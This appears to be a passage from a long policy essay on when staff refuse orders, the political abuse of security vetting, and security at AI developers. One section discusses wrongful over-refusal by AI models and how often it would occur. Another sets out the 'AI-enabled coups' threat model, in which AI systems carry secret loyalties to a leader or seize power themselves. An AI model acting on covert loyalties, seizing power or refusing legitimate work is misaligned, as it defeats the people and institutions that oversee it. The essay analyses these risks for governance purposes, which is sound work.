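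Accounts of Vasily Arkhipov's part in the Cuban missile crisis conflict more seriously. On 27 October 1962, American ships and aircraft were pursuing the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) published the account of Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept unit on board. Orlov recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, threatened to "blast them now", then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and a political officer, and decided to surface.

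Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the same brigade, said the crisis came after B-59 had surfaced. In his version, Savitsky thought the Americans were attacking and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer was blocking the stairway, so Savitsky couldn't get below quickly. Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were only signalling and called Savitsky back.

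The National Security Archive (2022), which collects declassified documents, notes that neither Orlov nor Ketov witnessed this exchange, and that the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. When Arkhipov spoke publicly about the incident in 1997, he avoided the subject of nuclear weapons and did not describe his own role. Peace News says Savitsky needed the consent of two other senior officers to fire, but the Archive's account mentions no such rule or vote.

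Hering asked a question, Tilley stated a reservation, and Petrov and Arkhipov corrected mistakes about what was happening. None of the four refused an order because it was unlawful. An organisation that wants obedient staff can still select people who check the facts under pressure, as Petrov and Arkhipov did, but deciding what to do with people like Hering and Tilley is harder.

### A narrow legal duty

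American military law punishes people who disobey lawful orders, and presumes that an order is lawful. Anyone who refuses an order risks a military judge ruling that it was lawful. The presumption doesn't apply to a plainly criminal order, such as one to shoot prisoners. Someone who commits a crime under orders can't use the orders as a defence if they knew the orders were unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. Lieutenant William Calley claimed he had followed orders when he killed civilians at My Lai, in Vietnam, in 1968, but a court-martial convicted him of murder.

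This duty covers obvious atrocities but gives little guidance in less clear cases. A soldier sent to patrol a city can't easily tell whether the deployment is legal when judges are still arguing about it. A missile crew knows even less about the reasons for its orders. At an AI company, an order to copy model weights to a server that the board doesn't know about might break company rules without being a crime.

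Even restating the duty to refuse illegal orders can cause political trouble. In November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress with military or intelligence backgrounds released a video telling service members that they could refuse illegal orders. The video did not name a specific order, but at the time American allies and some military officials were questioning the legality of strikes on suspected drug smugglers, and President Trump's use of the National Guard in American cities was being challenged in court.

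Trump called the video seditious behaviour "punishable by DEATH". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured one of the six lawmakers, Senator Mark Kelly, and began proceedings that could have reduced his rank and pay as a retired Navy captain. In February a grand jury refused to indict the lawmakers. Two days later a judge blocked Kelly's punishment as unconstitutional retaliation (Cole, 2026, *Judge says Pete Hegseth is unlawfully retaliating against Sen. Mark Kelly*).

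The government appealed, and at a hearing in May two of the three judges pointed out that military academies teach officers that they can disobey illegal orders, as Cole (2026) reports in *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth's bid to punish Mark Kelly*. The government's lawyer conceded that Kelly had never told anyone to disobey lawful orders, but argued that Hegseth had inferred that meaning, according to Law&Crime's *Astounded judges force DOJ lawyer to concede that Sen. Kelly never said 'disobey lawful orders'*. The appeal was still pending in mid-September, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026).

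The case concerns a retired officer's freedom of speech, so it is unlikely to settle which orders troops may refuse. People on active duty have less protection. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld the court-martial of an Army captain who had refused to train Special Forces medics and had publicly criticised the Vietnam War.

### Why organisations want obedience

Nuclear deterrence depends on an enemy believing that crews will launch if ordered. If crews were known to debate the morality of each order, an enemy might think it could attack safely. The Claims Court based its argument on discipline instead. It wrote that a commander of nuclear weapons must follow the standards set for the job, and that "wavering or hesitation" over an authentic order is unacceptable in a missile silo.

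Obedience also protects elected governments from their own armed forces. In 1957 President Eisenhower sent soldiers to Little Rock, Arkansas, to protect Black students entering a previously all-white school. Some of those soldiers may have sincerely believed in segregation. If soldiers could refuse any order they thought wrong, they could veto policies that voters, legislators and courts had approved, and some would do so for bad causes.

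People who refuse orders can also be mistaken. Suppose that one order in 1,000 is unlawful, and that staff refuse 90% of unlawful orders and 1% of lawful ones. Out of 1,000 orders, they would refuse about ten lawful ones and probably the unlawful one. Only about 8% of their refusals would be correct because unlawful orders are so rare, just as most people who fail a polygraph screen are innocent because few of the people screened are guilty.

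### Why tyrants need cooperation

Leaders who attempt a massacre or a coup need other people to carry weapons, guard prisoners, keep records and run communications. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, legislators managed to meet and vote against it within hours. The Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

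A leader can work around a few refusals. If a plan needs 100 officials and each has a 5% chance of refusing, about five will refuse, and the leader can probably replace them. If each has a 50% chance, the plan will probably collapse. Refusal can also spread quickly, as it did in Milgram's obedience experiments.

Staff's willingness to refuse orders matters most as a check on leaders, whom security staff can rarely vet or dismiss. It works whether a leader had bad intentions from the start or changed slowly in office, because staff need to judge only the order itself. But it may fail if staff have changed along with the leader and no longer see anything wrong with the order.

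### Selecting people who can do both

An organisation could test candidates with a mixture of orders, some unpleasant but lawful, some plainly unlawful and some unclear. It should count wrongful refusals and wrongful obedience separately, because someone who refused everything would never obey an unlawful order. The test would also need to include many unlawful orders. Someone who would obey one unlawful order in ten has a 35% chance of refusing all of them if the test includes ten, but only a 4% chance if it includes 30.

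People may act differently under pressure than they say they would in a test. Psychiatrists whom Milgram consulted before his experiments expected about one participant in 1,000 to reach the highest shock level, but most did in the standard version described earlier.

Unannounced drills would be more realistic. At an AI developer, a manager could ask an engineer to copy model weights without the required second approval, and see whether the engineer refuses and reports the request. Afterwards the company would have to explain the drill and make sure no weights had left its control. Missile crews are less suited to such drills because, in their training, only the codes distinguish a real launch from practice. A crew that suspected a test of its willingness to refuse might hesitate over a real order.

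Organisations can also assign judgement and quick obedience to different people. Military lawyers can review war plans long before anyone uses them, so that crews can act quickly on an authentic order. Such review doesn't help if a president orders something outside the reviewed plans. AI developers seldom have to act within half an hour, so they can let more people stop and question an order.

A refusal could then pause an order until an independent lawyer had reviewed it. In the earlier example, if the lawyer were as accurate as the staff and made unrelated mistakes, about 89% of upheld refusals would be correct. But 19% of unlawful orders would still go ahead because the staff or the lawyer would miss them. Results would be worse if the leader appointed the lawyer, since a friendly legal opinion could reassure people who might otherwise have refused.

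People also need to know that refusing won't end their careers. The Air Force could have moved Tilley to another job after his decertification, as its regulations required and its records board had recommended. An AI developer could make a similar promise to engineers who refuse in good faith, even if a reviewer later decides they were wrong. It could still punish someone who invented objections to disrupt the work, an exception the Claims Court also made for officers.

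### When the leader's office does the vetting

None of this works for long if the leader's own office chooses the staff, because that office suffers when someone refuses an order but may benefit when someone obeys an unlawful one. It also has more evidence against dissenters than against people who would obey anything, since refusing an order or criticising a superior leaves a record.

Even a moderate preference for loyal people adds up over several promotions. Suppose 20% of junior staff would refuse an unlawful order, and that they are half as likely as their colleagues to get each promotion. Their share falls to 11% after one promotion, 6% after two and 3% after three. The leader's closest subordinates would then be the people least likely to refuse, even without a purge. Ambitious staff would also learn to hide their doubts, as missile trainees had reason to do.

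The Kelly case also shows the danger of a conflict of interest. Hegseth decided what Kelly had meant, even though troops might one day refuse Hegseth's own orders. A separate body whose members serve fixed terms could judge such cases more fairly, and could require written evidence of misconduct before rejecting anyone for disloyalty.

### If AI replaces the people who could refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove the need for human cooperation altogether. Their argument has five steps:

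1. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and other workers.
2. These people can refuse to cooperate, which limits what a leader can do.
3. AI systems that could do their jobs would make their cooperation unnecessary.
4. Someone could make those systems loyal to a single leader, either openly or through secret loyalties that are hard to detect.
5. If only a few people had access to the most capable systems, nobody else could easily resist them.

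A small group, or even one person, could therefore seize power without persuading many others to help. According to a summary of *AI-enabled coups*, the people most likely to try are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and it could happen even in established democracies.

The argument is about systems that surpass top human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. Controlling a city would still require physical force, and machines can't yet do most of what soldiers and police do on the streets. But a leader might only need to replace the people whose refusal would most disrupt the plan, such as drone operators and communications staff, and use AI to identify others who might refuse.

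Human refusal may also be less valuable than the argument assumes, because people often obey terrible orders. Even so, a leader has to consider that some people will refuse. Replacing 1,000 soldiers with 1,000 copies of one AI model would remove most of that uncertainty, because the copies would usually all make the same decision, while soldiers decide partly independently. In the earlier formula for two-person rules, the correlation between the copies' decisions would be close to 1.

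Another objection is that a leader who gave an AI system enough power to stage a coup might lose control of it. That risk might deter a cautious leader, but an attempt could still do harm. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argues that a person attempting such a coup would also make it much easier for an AI system to seize power for itself, because they would have to trust the system with the coup and couldn't easily use other people to control it at the same time.

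### AI systems that refuse

If copies of a model usually make the same decision, training the model to refuse could make all of them refuse. Anthropic tries to do this with *Claude's constitution*, which sets out the values it wants its AI model, Claude, to have and compares Claude to the many people whose help a power grab has traditionally needed. According to a passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

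Under Claude's constitution, the legitimacy of a use of power depends on whether someone gained that power by a fair process, whether others can hold them to account, and whether they act openly. Claude may refuse to take part in a use of power it thinks illegitimate, but it should not deceive or sabotage the people responsible for overseeing it. An AI that actively resisted orders whenever it thought them illegitimate could itself become dangerous if its judgement were wrong.

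Such refusals would have the same base-rate problem as human ones. Suppose one request in a million is part of a real attempt to seize power, and the model wrongly refuses one in 10,000 of the others. It would make about 100 wrongful refusals for every correct one. This might be acceptable for a model that writes speeches, but much less so for one that runs an army's supplies.

A careful plotter could also divide the work so that each copy of the model received only a harmless part. One copy might write a staff rota, another might analyse radio traffic, and neither would have a reason to refuse. Organisations can keep human employees ignorant in the same way, although employees may still hear rumours or talk to one another.

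Some critics question whether a company should make these decisions at all. Lawfare asks where Anthropic gets the power to confer constitutional authority, and argues that a real constitution limits rulers to protect the people they govern. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes Anthropic's constitution as a tool for shaping the model's behaviour that doesn't legally bind the company.

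The concern is greater when a government depends on the model. If Claude refused a minister's order because it thought the order illegitimate, a private company's definition of legitimacy would have blocked an official who answers to voters. This is the old objection to letting soldiers veto policy, except that what one company wrote could affect every office that used the model. But making a model that obeyed every order would also be a political choice by its developer, and would favour whoever controlled the model.

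A developer could reduce this problem by training its model to refuse only acts that the law clearly forbids, such as cancelling an election or arresting legislators without legal grounds, and to refer doubtful cases to an independent court or inspector. This rule would be weaker in a country where the leader could change the law first.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, accepts that it is too early to make the constitution hard to amend, because Anthropic will need to correct it. But if a chief executive could change the passage on illegitimate power and order engineers to retrain the model, the model's willingness to refuse would depend on the engineers' willingness to refuse that order. A developer could require an outside body's consent before anyone changed the passage, and let any engineer who received such an order report it directly to that body.

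## Political abuse of loyalty and security vetting

A leader can rarely dismiss critics for their opinions, but can often call them security risks instead. The people who judge that claim usually work for the leader, and much of the evidence is secret. Governments have used this power against whole groups as well as individual opponents.

### The Lavender Scare

In February 1950 a State Department official told senators that 91 employees, most of them gay, had left the department as security risks. Their removal was part of a purge of gay government workers that historians call the Lavender Scare. A Senate committee then held hearings and concluded that gay people were unfit for government work, partly because foreign agents could threaten to expose them. President Eisenhower wrote this view into the rules for federal agencies with Executive Order 10450 in April 1953. Agencies could employ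 someone only if doing so was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", and the order listed "sexual perversion" as a concern alongside treason, sabotage and drunkenness.

Investigators often started from arrest records, anonymous letters or office gossip. They called the employee to an interview, usually without a lawyer, said they had information that he was gay and asked for his comment. They seldom revealed their source. They also pressed for the names of other gay employees. If each person named two colleagues and investigators questioned both, one arrest would lead to 30 more interviews in four rounds.

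Many of the accused resigned rather than appeal, because their families and future employers could have learned from an appeal why they were leaving. These resignations were poorly documented, and estimates of how many people lost their jobs range from about 5,000 to tens of thousands.

There was very little evidence for the blackmail claim. The committee's main example was Alfred Redl, an Austrian colonel who had sold secrets to Russia before the First World War, and historians still argue over whether he did it for money. The committee had no case of an American betraying secrets after being blackmailed over his sexuality. In 1957 a Navy board found no sound basis for treating gay people as a greater security risk than others, and the Navy kept the board's report secret for almost 20 years.

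The policy also created much of the blackmail risk it was supposed to prevent. A foreign agent could threaten a gay official with dismissal only because the government dismissed gay officials. Some risk would have remained without the purge, because exposure could also have led to prosecution or the loss of a family. But married officials who had affairs also had secrets to protect, and the government didn't purge them in the same way.

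The federal ban on gay employees took decades to reverse. Frank Kameny, an astronomer dismissed by the Army in 1957, lost his court case and became a leading campaigner against the ban. In 1969 a federal appeals court ruled that an agency had to show how an employee's homosexuality affected its work. The Civil Service Commission dropped its general ban in 1975, but officials could still count homosexuality against someone who needed a clearance. President Clinton ended that practice in 1995, 42 years after Eisenhower's order, and the State Department apologised in 2017.

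### Robert Oppenheimer's hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. When the Atomic Energy Commission confirmed his clearance in 1947, it already knew about most of his communist friends and relatives. He then opposed a rapid programme to build a hydrogen bomb and made an enemy of Lewis Strauss. By December 1953 Strauss chaired the commission, and it suspended Oppenheimer's clearance, largely because of the same friends and relatives.

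The case against Oppenheimer had some substance, because in 1943 he had lied to Army security officers about an approach made on behalf of the Soviet Union. But the written charges also covered his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, even though the government had asked for his advice on it.

The procedure used against Oppenheimer was badly unfair. The FBI tapped his telephone and passed on what he discussed with his lawyers. Before the hearing, the three board members spent days reading his FBI file with help from the lawyer who would argue against him. Oppenheimer's lawyer had no clearance, so he couldn't read the file and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed secrets.

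The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed by four to one, with Strauss in the majority. His consulting contract was due to expire the next day, so the commission could have let it lapse if it had only wanted to keep him away from secrets.

In December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision because the commission had broken its own rules, without holding a new hearing on the evidence. This came too late to help the career of Oppenheimer, who had died in 1967. But the commission's written rules and the hearing transcript made it possible to show what had gone wrong.

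### MI5 and the BBC

From the 1930s to the 1980s, MI5, Britain's domestic security service, secretly checked candidates for many jobs at the BBC. Officials feared that communists, and later other radicals, would use broadcasting for propaganda, especially in a war. MI5 advised the BBC on whether a candidate was a risk, and the BBC made the decision. The BBC marked some personnel files with a symbol that looked like a Christmas tree.

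The BBC didn't tell rejected candidates about MI5's checks, and it misled the public about them until *The Observer* exposed the system in 1985. The journalist Isabel Hilton lost a job at BBC Scotland in 1976, reportedly because MI5 objected to her links with a society that promoted friendship with China. MI5 could mistake a cultural interest for disloyalty, or one person for another. Candidates who didn't know about their files couldn't correct these mistakes.

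### What American courts will review

Americans who lose a clearance usually know about it, but have little chance of winning in court. The main reason is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a base that serviced nuclear-armed submarines. The Navy refused him a clearance because of convictions for assault and for illegally possessing a gun, two earlier gun convictions that he hadn't disclosed, and past drinking problems. He lost his job because every post at the base required a clearance.

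Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to three that the board could check whether the Navy had denied the clearance, followed the required procedure and considered moving Egan to another job, but couldn't decide whether the Navy's judgement was right. According to FindLaw's text of the opinion, the Navy had given Egan its reasons, access to the evidence, a chance to reply and an internal appeal, and had kept him on full pay until it removed him.

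The Egan ruling interpreted a law about federal employment, but the opinion also discussed the president's constitutional power over secrets. *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (Fisher, 2009) points out that officials and scholars now cite the opinion to claim much broader, even unchecked, presidential powers. Yet the opinion describes courts as reluctant to intervene "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", so Congress could allow more judicial review.

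Later in 1988 the Supreme Court decided *Webster v. Doe*, brought by a man the CIA had dismissed after he told the agency he was gay. It ruled that courts could hear his constitutional claims because Congress had not clearly barred this. Lower courts have disagreed ever since about whether they can also hear constitutional challenges to clearance decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* calls the question a recurring source of confusion. *Security-Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights* notes that the D.C. Circuit appeals court had never entertained such a challenge, although several judges in Washington seemed open to changing or clarifying the law.

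### Clearance revocations since 2025

In January 2025 President Trump revoked the clearances of about 50 former intelligence officials. Most had signed a 2020 letter suggesting that Russia was behind the release of emails from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son, and Trump accused them of trying to influence that year's election. In March he revoked the clearances of Biden, Hillary Clinton and others, including prosecutors who had brought cases against him, saying their access was no longer in the national interest. In April he revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former official who had called the 2020 election secure, and ordered the suspension of clearances held by people at Krebs's employer.

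Most former officials were no longer doing work that required classified information, so they lost little access. Mark Zaid, a lawyer on the March list, needed his clearance to represent clients in national security cases. His lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that Zaid had received no notice, investigation, interview or chance to appeal, according to Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit*. A federal judge ruled for Zaid in December 2025. The government said it would restore his clearance as ordered while it appealed, according to Law360's *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid*.

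Trump also ordered agencies to suspend clearances at law firms. The order against Perkins Coie accused the firm of "dishonest and dangerous activity" and cited its work for Clinton's 2016 campaign and its hiring of the company behind a dossier on Trump. The order against Jenner & Block mentioned that the firm had rehired a lawyer who had investigated Trump. Four firms sued and won in the lower court.

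The D.C. Circuit heard the government's appeals in the law firms' and Zaid's cases on 14 May 2026. Judge Cornelia Pillard asked whether a Democratic president could revoke the clearance of every lawyer who had represented a Republican. The government's lawyer said courts couldn't review that either and the only remedies were impeachment, elections or a change in the law, according to Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*. Foretek (2026), in *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*, reports that the government applied the same argument to revocations based on race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe.

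The appeals court apparently had not ruled on the law firms' cases by 19 November 2026. That day, *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court* (Simson, 2026) reported that the firms' lawyer could imagine the government taking the cases to the Supreme Court.

Intelligence officers who lost their jobs, rather than only their clearances, have had more success in court. In July 2026 another appeals court ruled that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had to follow their own rules on reassignment and appeal before dismissing officers who had worked on diversity programmes. Law & Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents* reports that the officers claimed only a right to the procedure, not a right to keep their jobs. The government has asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings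 Row*.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government can also declare a company untrustworthy. Anthropic supplied Claude to the US military under terms that banned its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses", and the company refused to drop those two limits.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he might designate it a "supply chain risk" or use a law that would treat it as essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the limits. On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that defence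 contractors could not do business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
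| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes, sabotage or subversion | No, "manipulating" a product is enough |
| Free speech and due process | The government violated both | The court rejected both claims |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, two votes to one |

The government argued that it couldn't trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models, citing the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The California court found that the government was retaliating for criticism. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude or enforce its limits on that use by technical means. The Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while those limits were in force. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The court added that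 the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit majority held that Anthropic manipulates its product by training Claude not to perform certain tasks. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns what Anthropic does, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority still found enough risk in the company's control over training and possible updates to uphold the designation.

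The Pentagon's concern is reasonable. A commander needs to know that software will work in an operation. A contractor may also build Claude into a product the military buys, and cancelling Anthropic's own contract would not remove it from that product. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the California decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

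The D.C. Circuit's reading is a problem because it could cover so many companies. Most AI developers train their models to refuse some requests, so a defense secretary might be able to designate nearly any of them. He would still have to find that the designation was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough, but he makes those findings himself. Seventeen former national security officials argued that Hegseth announced his decision four days before he formally made it and supplied the reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

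The surviving designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but it doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

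### Why executives need some discretion

The Supreme Court gave good reasons in *Egan* for leaving clearance decisions to the agencies that hold the secrets. A clearance decision is a prediction, which the court called "an inexact science at best", and it may depend on facts that are not the applicant's fault, such as having relatives in a hostile country. An outside body would also struggle to decide how much risk is acceptable.

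Ordinary standards of proof are poorly suited to security vetting decisions. The Merit Systems Protection Board asks whether the alleged facts are more likely than not to be true. But if there is a 5% chance that an engineer is a spy, a navy should probably keep her away from its submarines, even though she is almost certainly innocent. Proving a suspicion may also mean revealing an informant. And if a court wrongly restores someone's access, nobody can take back what that person learns.

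These arguments support giving officials discretion over how much risk to accept, but they don't require letting an official act for any reason. A judge doesn't need technical expertise to see that an official revoked a clearance because its holder refused to pay a bribe. Motives are often mixed, though, and a judge who looks for a political motive may restore access to someone who is both a critic and a real danger.

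Separating access from punishment would help. An agency could suspend a person's access immediately but keep paying them while someone else reviews the decision. The review would put the agency's secrets at no extra risk, and a mistaken suspension would mainly cost a few months' salary.

The remedies the government's lawyer offered are too slow for most individuals. A lawyer who loses his clients this year gets little help from an election three years away, and removing a president by impeachment requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

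### Safeguards against abuse

| Feature that invites abuse | Example | Safeguard | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague criteria | "Sexual perversion" in Eisenhower's order | Written reasons that cite conduct relevant to the job, and a list of forbidden reasons | Officials can find a permitted reason for a decision they made on other grounds |
| Secret evidence | Oppenheimer's FBI file | An independent lawyer with a clearance, who reads the file and argues for the person | The lawyer can't discuss the secrets with the client |
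| One decision-maker | Hegseth, who negotiated with Anthropic and then designated it | Different people to accuse, investigate and decide | The leader may appoint all of them |
| No appeal | Rejected BBC applicants | Notice, and review by a body outside the agency | Notice may warn a real spy |
| Reasons written afterwards | The memo on Anthropic | A dated record of the evidence before anyone announces a decision | An urgent threat may not leave time |

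Several of these safeguards already exist for people with access to nuclear weapons material. The Energy Department's programme, described earlier, gives employees a hearing with a lawyer and sworn witnesses, and a chance to appeal, so secrecy alone doesn't rule out a fair procedure.

Vague criteria are a particular problem when testing for value drift. A test of someone's values is closer to a test of their opinions than a credit check is, and a leader could easily label opposition as drift. This is another reason to limit such tests to how people use the power their job gives them.

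An outside auditor could also look for patterns that no single case reveals. Suppose that 10% of clearance holders have publicly criticised the leader. If revocations were unrelated to criticism, about two of every 20 would involve critics, and six or more would do so only about 1% of the time. Critics may also be more likely to leak secrets, so the auditor would have to read the files before concluding that there was abuse. But the agency would find the pattern much harder to dismiss than one person's complaint.

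Any president can change safeguards that were created by executive order. Congress could make them binding by law and let courts hear claims of political or discriminatory motive, which *Egan* permits. A president could veto such a law, and one who expected to use the power it restricted would have little reason to sign it. The law may have the best chance of passing when both parties fear what the next president will do, since whichever party won could otherwise revoke the clearances of the other party's lawyers.

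## Applying these checks to AI developers and the people who direct them

Two recent criminal cases, one still awaiting trial, concern engineers at leading AI developers. Neither involves stolen model weights, but both show what ordinary security measures can and can't detect among technical staff. It is much less clear how the same measures would deal with an executive or a president who gives the orders.

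### Linwei Ding and the borrowed badge

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019 and gave him access to confidential information about the data centres where it trains AI models. According to the indictment, he began uploading this information to a personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding* reports that prosecutors presented evidence at his trial about more than 2,000 pages of this information. The material covered chips, networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work together.

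A start-up in China also offered Ding a job as chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors also said he had an intern use his Google identity card several times so that he would seem to be in the office while he was in China promoting Zhisuan.

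In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August, finding too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and in September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

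Vetting Ding in 2019 could not have revealed a company he founded in 2023. Monitoring was more likely to catch him, but Google's Facade system is weak at detecting people who misuse files relevant to their own work, and Ding's job gave him access to confidential files of this kind. The badge records showed only where his card was. A company can detect when a card and its owner are in different places by comparing card entries with where people log in.

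The failed espionage counts also show how hard it is to establish motive. After an 11-day trial, prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to help the Chinese government, and a security officer with a questionnaire and an hour's interview would know far less than they did.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it in about two days earlier, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer whom OpenAI had hired in July 2025, installed the device. He has pleaded not guilty.

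The room had no camera at the time, so no footage shows anyone installing the device. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* describes the other evidence in the complaint. Cameras elsewhere recorded Alfozan near the room, which he had no authority to use. By early October the room had a camera, which allegedly recorded him checking behind the television. Prosecutors say he had asked a productivity tool where the company's leaders met. They also say someone used a chatbot account associated with his wife to ask how to capture audio and encrypt a memory card.

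The account of the case changed as it went on. The table draws on The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段* and The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

| Date in 2026 | Prosecutors and the court | The defence |
|---|---|---|
| 18–19 October | Prosecutors said a member of the Saudi royal family had tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI initiative. The judge refused bail. | He was seeking US citizenship and had an interview on 6 November. |
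| 6 November | He faced one charge, intercepting oral communications, with a maximum of five years in prison. | He pleaded not guilty. The Saudi military official who booked his wife's flight was her brother-in-law. |
| Mid-November | Prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government. | |
| 24 November | Prosecutors said one of his devices held 540 recordings, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings. The judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond. | His lawyer expected most or all of the government's concerns to prove "illusory". |

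According to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*, prosecutors also said at the November bail hearing that they had found trade-secret material on his computer. That doesn't necessarily contradict their earlier statement, because an engineer may have such material for his work. The trial is due to begin on 20 January, but the defence plans to seek a delay.

OpenAI says it used AI to identify the employee and has no sign that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. The company didn't answer the Los Angeles Times' questions, so it is hard to tell how much the AI added to the camera footage. Identifying him was also easier than predicting betrayal, because OpenAI already knew that someone had planted a device, and roughly when and where.

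### Five levels of trust in the SL5 draft

Security specialists have drafted much stricter rules for developers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company could protect its models against the most capable states. The rules are designed for an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The specialists' non-profit task force wants developers to be able to reach this standard, Security Level 5, by 2028 or 2029. The March 2026 version is a preliminary draft.

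A company would assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on the access it gives to critical infrastructure and to "covered models", which are powerful enough to need this protection. The levels range from ordinary office access at level 1 to custody of model weights at level 5.

| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | Obligations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Detailed disclosure form | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality and acceptance of monitoring |
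| 3 | The same form, with deeper checks | Heavier than at level 2 | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Verified interviews with the person and their references | Heavier again | Notice of travel; acceptance of two-person approval |
| 5 | Verified interviews, as at level 4 | Intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

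The disclosure form is modeled on the government's clearance questionnaire, but the company can check the answers only against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. The company would rescreen people every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. Over five years, that means three rescreenings at level 1 and four at level 5, so the levels differ much more in the depth of screening than in its frequency. Both intervals are short enough that reviewers could miss slow change if they looked back only to the previous review.

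Critical operations on covered models would need approval from two authorised people, at least one of them a level 5 custodian if the operation involves weights. The company could enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between them or by using software that waits for both approvals. In the most secure areas, called Red Zones, two authorised people would have to be present at all times, and everyone below level 5 would need a constant escort.

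Red Zones would also have soundproofing, double-door entrances and no wireless devices, which would make it harder to hide a recorder. But they cover places where a company stores or processes protected information, so an ordinary conference room would qualify only if the company recognised that executives' conversations there can be as sensitive as the information engineers store.

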